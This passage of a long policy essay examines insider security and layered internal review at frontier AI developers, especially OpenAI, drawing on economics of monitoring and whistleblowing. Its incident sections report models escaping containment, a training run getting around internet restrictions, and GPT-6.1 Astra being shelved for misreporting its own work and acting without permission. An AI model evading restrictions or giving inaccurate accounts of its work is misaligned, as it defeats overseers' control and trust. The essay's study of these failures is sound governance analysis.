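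OpenAI recovered no files from the device's memory card. In October, it said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. But in a filing of 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, 2026). Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI that September, many of which included discussion of possible trade secrets. If the prosecutors are right, OpenAI's October statement was accurate about computer files but left out most of what the company had lost.

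It is unclear whether the recordings were meant for anyone else. Shortly before that filing, prosecutors said they were not aware of evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse granted bail of $1 million, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The next day prosecutors asked the court to return the engineer to custody, citing his extensive contacts with Saudi officials, as KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports. His lawyers call him an overcurious tinkerer who meant no harm. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

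Another allegation concerns ordinary access. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that the Saudi engineer repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI productivity tool, for details of the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and a Saudi state-backed AI company. An AI assistant that can search everything an employee is allowed to open makes loose permissions much more dangerous, because the employee can type a question instead of reading thousands of old documents, which few people would do on the chance of finding something.

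### One repository for most of the code

A Reuters investigation published by NDTV in November 2026 raised similar concerns. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that the company kept most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now search through it. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments in which researchers test new models.

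OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains no model weights and only some of its code. It also said that it had restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly. The two accounts are compatible, because the weights can be well protected while hundreds of smaller techniques that no one has marked as sensitive remain open to every engineer.

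A shared repository lets engineers reuse one another's work and fix a fault everywhere at once, and it lets safety researchers check how another team built something. But when staff have wide access, so does anyone who takes over one of their accounts. The security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and reached the shared repository from there.

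OpenAI has been putting more effort into security. One of Reuters' sources said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. In a post of 3 November, reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), OpenAI announced that Cathedral Systems would test its defences. Cathedral Systems is a start-up that says it hacked into Anthropic in October. OpenAI also raised its rewards to as much as $172,000 for people who report serious flaws.

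### AI that looks for leakers

OpenAI reportedly uses AI to find out who has talked to the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal leakers* summarizes a report in The Information, which relied on one person familiar with the matter. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, security staff give the text to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The tool points to files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them.

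It is unclear whether the tool has ever caught anyone, and OpenAI has published no error rate. Its usefulness must depend heavily on how widely the company shares its documents. If 400 people could read the leaked memo and one of them leaked it, even a perfect search would leave 399 innocent suspects, compared with three if only four people could read it. The leaker may not even be on the list, because someone with access could have told them what the memo said. OpenAI credits AI with identifying the engineer in the recorder case, but one success, if the court confirms it, would not show how often such a system points to the wrong person.

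A developer could measure how often the tool makes false accusations by running it on old leaks whose source is already known, mixed with articles based on information the developer published itself. Until it has done so, it should treat the tool's answer as a reason to investigate further and never as grounds for discipline. The tool also can't distinguish a sold secret from a warning that an employee was legally entitled to give, so someone other than the manager embarrassed by the article should decide when to use it.

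### What experiments on monitoring found

Much of personnel security is based on custom, and Martin and Mercer concede that the evidence for many of its practices is limited. Economists have better evidence from other kinds of work.

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken tested the effect of audits on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages before they started building that they would certainly be audited. To measure theft, he had engineers dig up samples of the finished roads and estimate their true cost, then compared this with what the villages said they had spent. In villages that did not expect an audit, a little over a quarter of the money was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced this by about eight percentage points. Inviting more villagers to meetings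 where officials had to account for the money had little effect on average.

This is a large effect for a simple measure, but roughly a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. Auditing every project doesn't guarantee that all theft is detected, because an auditor can check every receipt without noticing that the road is too thin. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the project jobs to their relatives, which was harder for an auditor to object to. Similarly, reviewers at an AI developer who count completed safety tests could confirm that every test was done without noticing that some were worthless.

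Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer and colleagues studied more ordinary cheating in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002). Employees of a telephone fundraising company earned more for each donation they reported, so some of them invented donations. The company phoned some of the supposed donors to check. For the experiment, the company varied how many of the false reports it told employees about, and made enough extra calls to measure the true number. When detection seemed less likely, a significant fraction of employees cheated more. But a substantial proportion did not respond, and employees who thought the company treated them well were less likely to take advantage.

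Developers can learn from the call centres that monitoring matters for some people however good the average employee is, and that treating staff decently seems to reduce the number of such people. But a fundraiser who invents a donation is very different from an engineer who steals model weights for a foreign state, and decent treatment would probably do little to stop a spy.

Control can also backfire. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave one player 120 points and let that player give any number of them to a second player, who received double. The second player could first demand a minimum. When the second player could demand 5 points, the first player gave about 25 on average if left free and about 12 if the minimum was imposed. When the second player could demand 20 points, the averages were about 27 and 25. The low minimum offended people and prevented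 very little, while the higher one forced people to give almost enough to offset the giving it discouraged.

Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner later repeated the weaker versions with 476 people. They found hidden costs again, but usually not large enough to make control a bad choice. The participants were also strangers playing for small sums, with nothing comparable to model weights to steal. The experiments still suggest that a developer should avoid rules that prevent little and express distrust, such as tracking how long people are at their keyboards. Requiring a second approval to copy the weights prevents much more, and staff won't find it insulting if the chief executive needs one too.

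### Slower research and frightened staff

The most obvious drawback of these controls is lost time. If 1,000 researchers each wait half an hour a day for permissions and approvals, the company loses 500 hours of work a day, about as much as 60 full-time employees would do. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Reuters, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense.

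A thief could also gain a great deal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone who stole two years' worth of techniques could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power.

Stricter controls are more burdensome. The first two levels of the RAND scale for know-how impose a minimal burden. At the top two, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting know-how to reduce productivity more than protecting model weights would, because everyone discusses that knowledge in daily conversation.

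Keeping teams' work separate can also make a model less safe. A tester who can't see how a team trained its model may miss the reason for an odd result, and a researcher can notice a fault shared by two projects, and warn both teams, only if she has access to both. Safety staff therefore often need broader access than their numbers or seniority would suggest, and that access needs to be logged more carefully.

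Monitoring can also make staff afraid, an effect that is hard to measure. Employees who believe that an automated system scans all their messages may stop putting doubts in writing, which leaves less evidence when something goes wrong. They may also avoid academics, journalists and even regulators, since any contact with an outsider could look suspicious after a leak. If they do, the company loses outside critics who might have spotted its mistakes, and staff lose the professional ties that help them refuse a bad order.

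The best compromise is probably to be very strict about a few things and relaxed about most others. Developers should tightly restrict access to weights, live system prompts, safeguards and logs, and require two approvals for it. They shouldn't routinely read most messages between colleagues.

### What the law allows

American law gives employers a lot of freedom to monitor their own systems. The federal wiretap law, which underlies the charge against the OpenAI engineer, also applies to his employer, but it allows interception with consent. Companies usually get that consent through a policy that staff accept when they join. California is stricter about confidential conversations, which can be recorded only if everyone taking part agrees. The state's consumer privacy act, which has fully covered employees since 2023, also requires large companies to tell staff what personal data they collect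 and why, and to let them request a copy.

The US National Labor Relations Act protects employees' right to discuss pay and working conditions and to act together to improve them, whether or not they have a union. An employer that spies on such activity may be breaking the law, so using a tool to search Slack for whoever wrote a petition about unsafe working conditions would be risky. However, the Act does not protect supervisors and managers, and it may not cover a concern about danger to the public if the concern is unrelated to the employees' own working conditions. Whistleblower laws provide some of the protection that the Act does not.

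Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where data protection law requires staff monitoring to be necessary and proportionate. Employers must generally assess the risks before they start highly intrusive monitoring. The European Convention on Human Rights also applies there. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages and dismissed him. The Romanian courts had failed to check, among other things, whether the company had told him in advance how far its monitoring would go.

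These laws protect employees' privacy and their right to organise, but they do little to ensure that monitoring serves the public. A company can comply with all of them while its executives alone decide what to look for.

### Who reads the logs

Security staff are insiders too, with unusually wide access. They can read other people's messages and decide which alerts to drop. The usual safeguard is to log their actions in a system they can't edit and have someone outside their team review the logs. This doesn't protect against an executive who manages both the security team and the reviewer.

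OpenAI employees told Frenkel and colleagues that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. This arrangement can work well against an engineer who steals, since both men would want to stop her. It works badly if the suspicious request comes from the president, because the security chief would have to investigate a more senior colleague. "Security teams don't have a veto," the recruiter Kathy Lavinder told Reuters in *Help wanted*, as published by The Straits Times. She was talking about executives who ignore advice on their private lives, but a security officer who wants to question an executive's access to a model has the same problem.

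Instead, a board committee could automatically receive copies of the log entries for a few kinds of event: access to the weights, removal of a safeguard, changes to a live model's instructions, deletion of safety test results, and any alteration of the logs. OpenAI's board has a safety and security committee, which Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined in 2024. Such a committee can't read millions of entries, and if management chooses the extracts, the committee will learn only what management wants it to know. A reviewer whom the executives can't dismiss could read the shorter list, which would contain nobody's private messages.

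Such a copy would make it easier for an engineer to refuse if her manager told her to delete a bad test result. She would have a good excuse, because the deletion would not stay secret, and the manager would risk detection as well.

No leading developer is publicly known to send its staff logs automatically to anyone independent of management. xAI's promise to publish Grok's instructions may come closest, since it would let anyone see what had changed. Readers would still have to trust xAI that Grok was using the published text.

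## Layers of internal review

Access limits and logs deal with what one employee might do alone, but many people decide together whether to release a model. Developers try to make that decision safer by having several groups review it in turn. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the elements these companies' policies share. But a company can have many reviewers and still release a dangerous model if they all depend on the executive who wants to launch it.

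### One release, step by step

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. The research team that built the model knows it best, including odd behaviour that nobody has written down. Executives appoint the team's managers. The team can stop work on the model, but has spent months on it and wants to see it released.

OpenAI has tried to require staff to stop work in some cases, but even a clear instruction doesn't guarantee that someone will stop an expensive run quickly. In July 2026, two of its models escaped containment and breached the developer platform Hugging Face, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI then told its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm, according to Help Net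 Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 20 September, a model in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later.

The safety team then tests the finished model. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety team under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Early involvement helps because testers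 can get a flaw fixed while the model is still in training. But one vice president is now responsible for both research progress and the tests that may delay it.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the test results go into a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report then sets out how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, and how well they work. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

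Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones, but it can't stop the release. The framework allows the leadership to decide without the group, so that the group cannot "filibuster".

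The chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The chief executive also controls the budget for the safety work that informs the decision.

The Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. Its members are on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse the chief executive's decision. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had often asked for more data before a final review. But the committee can act only on what it knows, and most of its information comes from people the chief executive appoints. Staff can ask for a summary of the test results and the internal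 review group's recommendation, and some write to the committee directly, as three dismissed researchers did in October 2026.

The last layer would be an auditor who checks whether the people in the other layers did their jobs. OpenAI's framework provides for outside audits of its security, but not of the review process.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI added earlier checkpoints. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI aspires to make these documents safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that other dangerous industries use to show that a system is safe enough. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would sign off on a run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the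 commentator thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff, so that approval doesn't rest with one level of management.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also requires a safety review before employees start using a model for practical work and another before its release. The earlier review matters because a model can do harm while only employees are using it. However, OpenAI writes that the findings "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves unclear when this is required.

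The executives can also loosen the rules that bind them, because the advisory group only recommends changes to the framework and the leadership decides. The 2025 framework tells OpenAI to halt development of a model with "Critical" hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, the company called its original framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In early September, it announced that GPT-6 Astra, its newest model, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had tightened its security by then and may have judged this was enough.

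### The three lines of defence

Many large companies organise their risk work in three lines of defence. The people who run an activity form the first line and are responsible for its risks. Specialists in the second line help them, set limits and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two work and reports to the board. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) notes that most listed companies use this scheme, especially in finance.

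In the three lines model of risk management, OpenAI's researchers are the first line, and its safety team and advisory group are roughly the second. Schuett found no public information indicating that any frontier developer had the third line, internal audit.

His case for internal audit starts from how little the board knows. Outside directors work part-time and rely for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far it can trust that account. For example, the safety team might report that a model passed 48 of 50 tests, and the auditor might add that the people who trained the model chose the tests and left out the one it was most likely to fail.

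Schuett suggests that such a team could examine how the company decides which tests to run, sit in on discussions of the results, and hire outsiders to attack its security. It could also check whether the company follows its own safety policy, since staff who know that a pause would be very expensive have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though this may be because well-run companies are more likely to invest in it.

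He concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. Few people know both auditing and AI, and an auditor who can't judge a test will end up checking only that the paperwork is complete. He therefore wants outside auditors as well.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish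 it independently.

The commentator welcomes the agreements but points out that Altman had promised outsiders the same access as employees. Apollo's task also differs from an internal auditor's, because it will study models and safeguards and is not tasked with investigating whether an executive ignored the advisory group.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gives more formal power to one person. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since revised, a responsible scaling officer had to approve important training and release decisions. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether the safeguards were sufficient, and the company reported their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer also had to notify the board of serious breaches of the policy. Anthropic committed to an outside review, about once a year, of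 whether it was following the policy's main procedures, which is closer to an audit than anything in OpenAI's framework.

An officer who can withhold approval is a stronger check than a group that can only advise. But in 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who helped lead the research he was supposed to restrain. The trust's members are better placed to object because they have no financial interest in the company. However, their main power is to choose directors, and they don't approve individual releases.

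Google DeepMind relies on committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework required staff to write a response plan when a model came close to a dangerous ability, and one or more internal councils had to approve it. These included DeepMind's own AGI Safety Council and a compliance council at Google. The power to approve plans gave the councils more than an advisory role, but company leaders ran them. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, sits above the councils, but it also has to oversee search, advertising and driverless cars. Alphabet has an internal audit department, but such departments have traditionally concentrated on finance.

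Other developers may do less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing overall grades for safety.

### What Europe and Illinois require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, turns something like the three lines into a written commitment. Signing is voluntary, but it is a convenient way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Companies that sign must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning and monitoring the most serious risks, and for providing assurance that the whole system works. A board committee would normally oversee the risks, and the head of internal audit could provide the assurance. The executive in charge of monitoring must not also run research or product development.

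The code also requires companies to give these people enough money, staff and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples of such a culture include letting staff challenge decisions, surveying them anonymously about whether they feel able to do so, and making sure pay doesn't reward excessive risk-taking.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company meets such duties. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes, while a US company in the group is responsible for complying with California's law. The legal duties cover smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. OpenAI also promises to reassess the document at least once a year and to publish the reasons for any important change within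 30 days.

The public framework does not name the executive who does the monitoring, so outsiders can't tell whether that person also helps to run research. The parent company can replace the Irish directors, so they are unlikely to resist the chief executive. But they have their own legal duties, and a director who might have to answer to a European regulator has a reason to ask for the test results.

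An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rigor of these audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor, since an auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors wrongly passed far fewer plants, and the plants reduced their pollution. Regulators could arrange audits of AI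 developers in the same way. OpenAI has announced support for a California bill on standards for AI auditors. The bill could address auditors' competence but would not by itself remove their incentive to please a client.

### When layers add up

Suppose three reviewers examine a model in turn, and each misses 10% of dangerous flaws. If their mistakes are independent, a flaw gets past all three with a probability of

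0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that a fifth of each reviewer's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a boss they are all afraid of or a faulty set of test data. This shared cause lets through 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, of flaws. Each reviewer also misses 8% for separate reasons. The total is about

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.0205, or 2%

Of 1,000 dangerous flaws, about 20 would now get through instead of one. A fourth reviewer with the same weakness would make almost no difference, because all four would still miss the 2% of flaws that come from the shared cause. Reducing the shared part from a fifth of misses to a tenth would cut the share of flaws that get through to about 1.1%. A company that already has three reviewers should therefore focus on making them more different from one another.

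Nuclear engineers use such calculations because backup systems can fail together. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded almost all the emergency generators at once. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, wants AI developers to have the redundancy of nuclear plants and busy airports, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would not provide that redundancy, because they could all miss the same problem.

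At OpenAI, the advisory group, the chief executive and the board committee may all rely on the same Capabilities Report. If the model behaved better in the tests than it does in real use, all three will probably be wrong. Having another team repeat the most important tests, using its own methods and without seeing the original results, would protect the public more than asking another committee to read the report. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies.

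The calculation also assumes that every reviewer can stop a release. An advisory group reduces the risk only when the decision-maker follows its advice. If the group catches 90% of dangerous flaws but the chief executive overrules it a third of the time, it stops only 60% of them.

### Collusion between supervisor and supervised

Reviewers can also fail because they have made a bargain with the people they review. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole analysed an organisation in which a principal hires a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the agent would like to hide. The supervisor can't forge evidence but can withhold it, and the agent may offer something in return. Tirole argues that the principal has to design the supervisor's rewards with this bargain in mind.

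In a simple version, the supervisor reports the evidence if

s ≥ λG

where s is what the supervisor gains by reporting, G is what the agent gains from silence, and λ is the share of that gain that the agent can pass on. Suppose that a product head will get a $2 million bonus if a model launches on time, and that the head of testing has found a flaw. The product head can't hand over cash, but can offer support for a promotion or extra staff. If such favours are worth half of what the product head stands to gain, the board has to make reporting worth at least $1 million to the head of testing.

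Paying testers for each flaw invites trivial reports, so it is easier to reduce G by not tying bonuses to launch dates. Moving reviewers between teams lowers λ, since people exchange favours most readily when they expect to work together for years. The advisory group's one-year terms might help for the same reason, but not if the executive who wants the launch decides who is reappointed. Sending test results automatically to the board committee, like the log entries, would prevent the supervisor from hiding them. If both people own a lot of the company's shares, they don't need a bargain, since each already gains when a flaw looks minor.

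### Borrowing from independent agencies

Governments have tried to protect some supervisors from the people they might displease. The US Federal Reserve sets interest rates, and a president facing an election usually wants lower rates. Fed governors therefore serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself from interest on the securities it holds.

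Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposes similar safeguards for groups such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the team that tests for dangerous abilities. The board would have to ratify appointments to these groups, and members would report directly to it. They would be protected from removal, and a separate fund that did not depend on the company's growth would pay for their work. Caputo also criticises the one-year terms, which leave little time to build up experience.

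These changes would lower r, what a person loses by refusing an improper order. A member of the group who finds a model unsafe could tell the board without risking her job or her team's budget. She would be less independent near the end of her term if she hoped for another post in the company, so longer terms without reappointment would be better still.

A team of sixty people who cost $1 million a year each would need a fund of $300 million for five years. The fund could not consist of company shares, because the testers would then again gain from a quick launch. They would also need guaranteed computing power, because an executive who can't dismiss them could still deny them the machines to run their tests.

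Caputo's main proposal protects the reviewers' voice but doesn't give them a veto. A modest addition would let the group delay a release for two weeks, or until the board committee met. The chief executive could then no longer present the board with a model that millions of people were already using, and a handful of reviewers could not block a release indefinitely.

Internal review still depends on a board that is willing to act and able to stay in place once it has. After the failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023, Caputo doubts that internal institutions are enough, and he wants outside regulation as well.

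### Delay and blurred responsibility

One objection to adding checks is that they slow the company down. Suppose each of three reviewers wrongly stops 5% of safe models. At least one of them will then stop about 14% of safe models (1 − 0.95³). If each mistake delays a release by four weeks, the average delay is about four days per release. That seems acceptable if the checks prevent a disaster, though real reviews also take time when nobody objects. Monitoring also costs money. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded system adds an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitors.

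Caputo accepts that friction diverts resources from delivering the benefits of AI. American courts have become hostile to independent agencies partly because such agencies obstruct an elected president. He replies that a president at least serves the public, whereas a developer's drive for profit can conflict with its duty to the public. Schuett adds that a delay can also benefit the company. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

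These replies are weaker when a rival is close behind. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI would have to say publicly that it had done so, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Only a law that applies to every developer can remove this competitive pressure, and the Illinois audits at least impose the same duty on the large ones.

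A more worrying objection is that layers of review make everyone less careful. A tester may let a doubtful result pass because the advisory group will look at it, while the group assumes the tester has already checked it. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking concluded that the three lines of defence had given banks a false sense of security and blurred who was responsible for what. It also found that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making the money.

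Three reviewers who rely on each other could do little better than one careful reviewer. Suppose that having colleagues to rely on makes each of the three miss 30% of flaws instead of 10%. If their mistakes were independent, only 2.7% of flaws would get past all three. But if a fifth of each reviewer's misses had a shared cause, about 7.4% would get through, not much less than the 10% that one careful reviewer would miss.

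The best remedy is to give each layer a different question and make one named person responsible for answering it. The head of safety could certify that the tests were adequate, the advisory group could judge the remaining risk, and the chief executive could give written reasons for accepting it. Schuett also warns that boards can tire of reading reports from many reviewers. A single report with a list of the reviewers' disagreements would be easier to use.

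### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. One improvement was that it was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said, as quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

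The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can find a serious problem and that its leaders sometimes act on the results. OpenAI stopped even though its annual developer conference was the next day and, in thezvi's view, its rival Anthropic had the better model at the time.

But it was a fairly easy case. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, other models were nearly ready, and OpenAI hoped to train a better version from the same base. The model's flaws, such as lying about its work, would also have annoyed paying customers, and public scrutiny was intense after the summer's incidents. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, and a company that cared only about profit might well have made it too.

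The public does not know whether the advisory group recommended against the release or whether the board committee played any part. The decision is therefore little evidence of whether these bodies could stop a launch the chief executive wanted. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people, when a rival was about to release something similar.

OpenAI could make its layers of review easier to judge by publishing, after each release decision, what the advisory group recommended, what the chief executive decided, and whether the board committee asked for a change. After a few years, outsiders could see how often executives overruled the group and what happened when they did. The public knows of the committee's two formal requests for delay because its chair had to testify in a lawsuit.

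## How staff raise concerns and what follows

Every layer of review depends on people passing on what they know. If executives leave a bad test result out of their briefing to a board committee, the committee learns of it only if an employee reports it.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that the US Congress seemed to spend little time checking on government agencies because it mostly used a method that took less effort. In police-patrol oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work for violations on their own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, they give citizens and interest groups ways to see what an agency is doing and complain about it, and they step in when someone complains. Police patrols waste time on work that harmed nobody and miss violations outside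 the sample, whereas fire alarms direct legislators to violations that someone cares about and leave most of the work of finding them to the people who complain.

Relying on complaints from the public works well for a polluted river, because the neighbours can smell it. The people an AI model might harm can't see how a company trains or tests it, so they have nothing to complain about until the harm is done. Routine inspections are difficult too, since an inspector depends on the company for most of the evidence. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and complained that it had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

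Secrecy therefore leaves staff as almost the only people who can raise an alarm in time. Research on corporate fraud suggests that employees are good at this and often suffer for it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) exposed 7%. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. AI developers probably depend on their staff even more, because journalists and investors can find traces of fraud in published accounts but not traces of a skipped safety test.

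The number of people who know about a danger matters as well. If 20 people know that a test never took place, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If 20 people know about a problem and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If only three people know, it falls to about 14%. Keeping projects separate protects secrets from theft, but it also reduces the number of people who could raise a concern. Fear makes a report less likely too, by lowering each person's chance of reporting. If each of the 20 has only a 1% chance, the chance that anyone reports is about 18%. Real figures may be lower still, because people tend to wait for someone else to report when they know others are aware of the problem.

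Alarms can also be false. Arthur Lupia and McCubbins argued in 1994 that legislators learn from an alarm only if they have reason to believe the person who raised it, such as when that person would be punished for lying or loses something by speaking up. A researcher who risks millions of dollars in shares to report a danger is probably sincere, though she may still be wrong.

### From the manager to the press

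If a tester discovers that nobody is watching the logs while a dangerous model runs, her manager is usually the best person to tell, because he may be able to fix the problem the same day and no secrets leave the company. But he may also have set the deadline that caused the problem, and he can end the matter by not passing it on. She should put the warning in writing so that nobody can later deny receiving it.

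An internal hotline lets an employee report a concern without going through her manager or giving her name. Anonymity gives her little protection in a team of six, where the details of the report may identify her. The report can also stall if the people who read it work for the executives it concerns. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in 2020 that US companies whose staff made more use of internal reporting systems later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements, although executives sometimes see heavy use as a sign of trouble. Staff may leave a hotline unused simply because they don't trust it.

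The board can overrule the chief executive, but its members naturally respond to a warning by asking him whether it is true. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. According to NDTV, some staff concluded from these conversations that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

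A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also lets an employee disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. The report can still fail if no law forbids what the employee saw, if the official doesn't understand the report, or if a dangerous test is over before anyone reads it.

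Staff can reach the public fastest through the press, but this route offers the least legal protection. A journalist can refuse to name a source, but the employer can search its own systems to identify them, as OpenAI reportedly does using AI. The employer can dismiss, and perhaps sue, an employee who shared confidential documents.

### What the law protects

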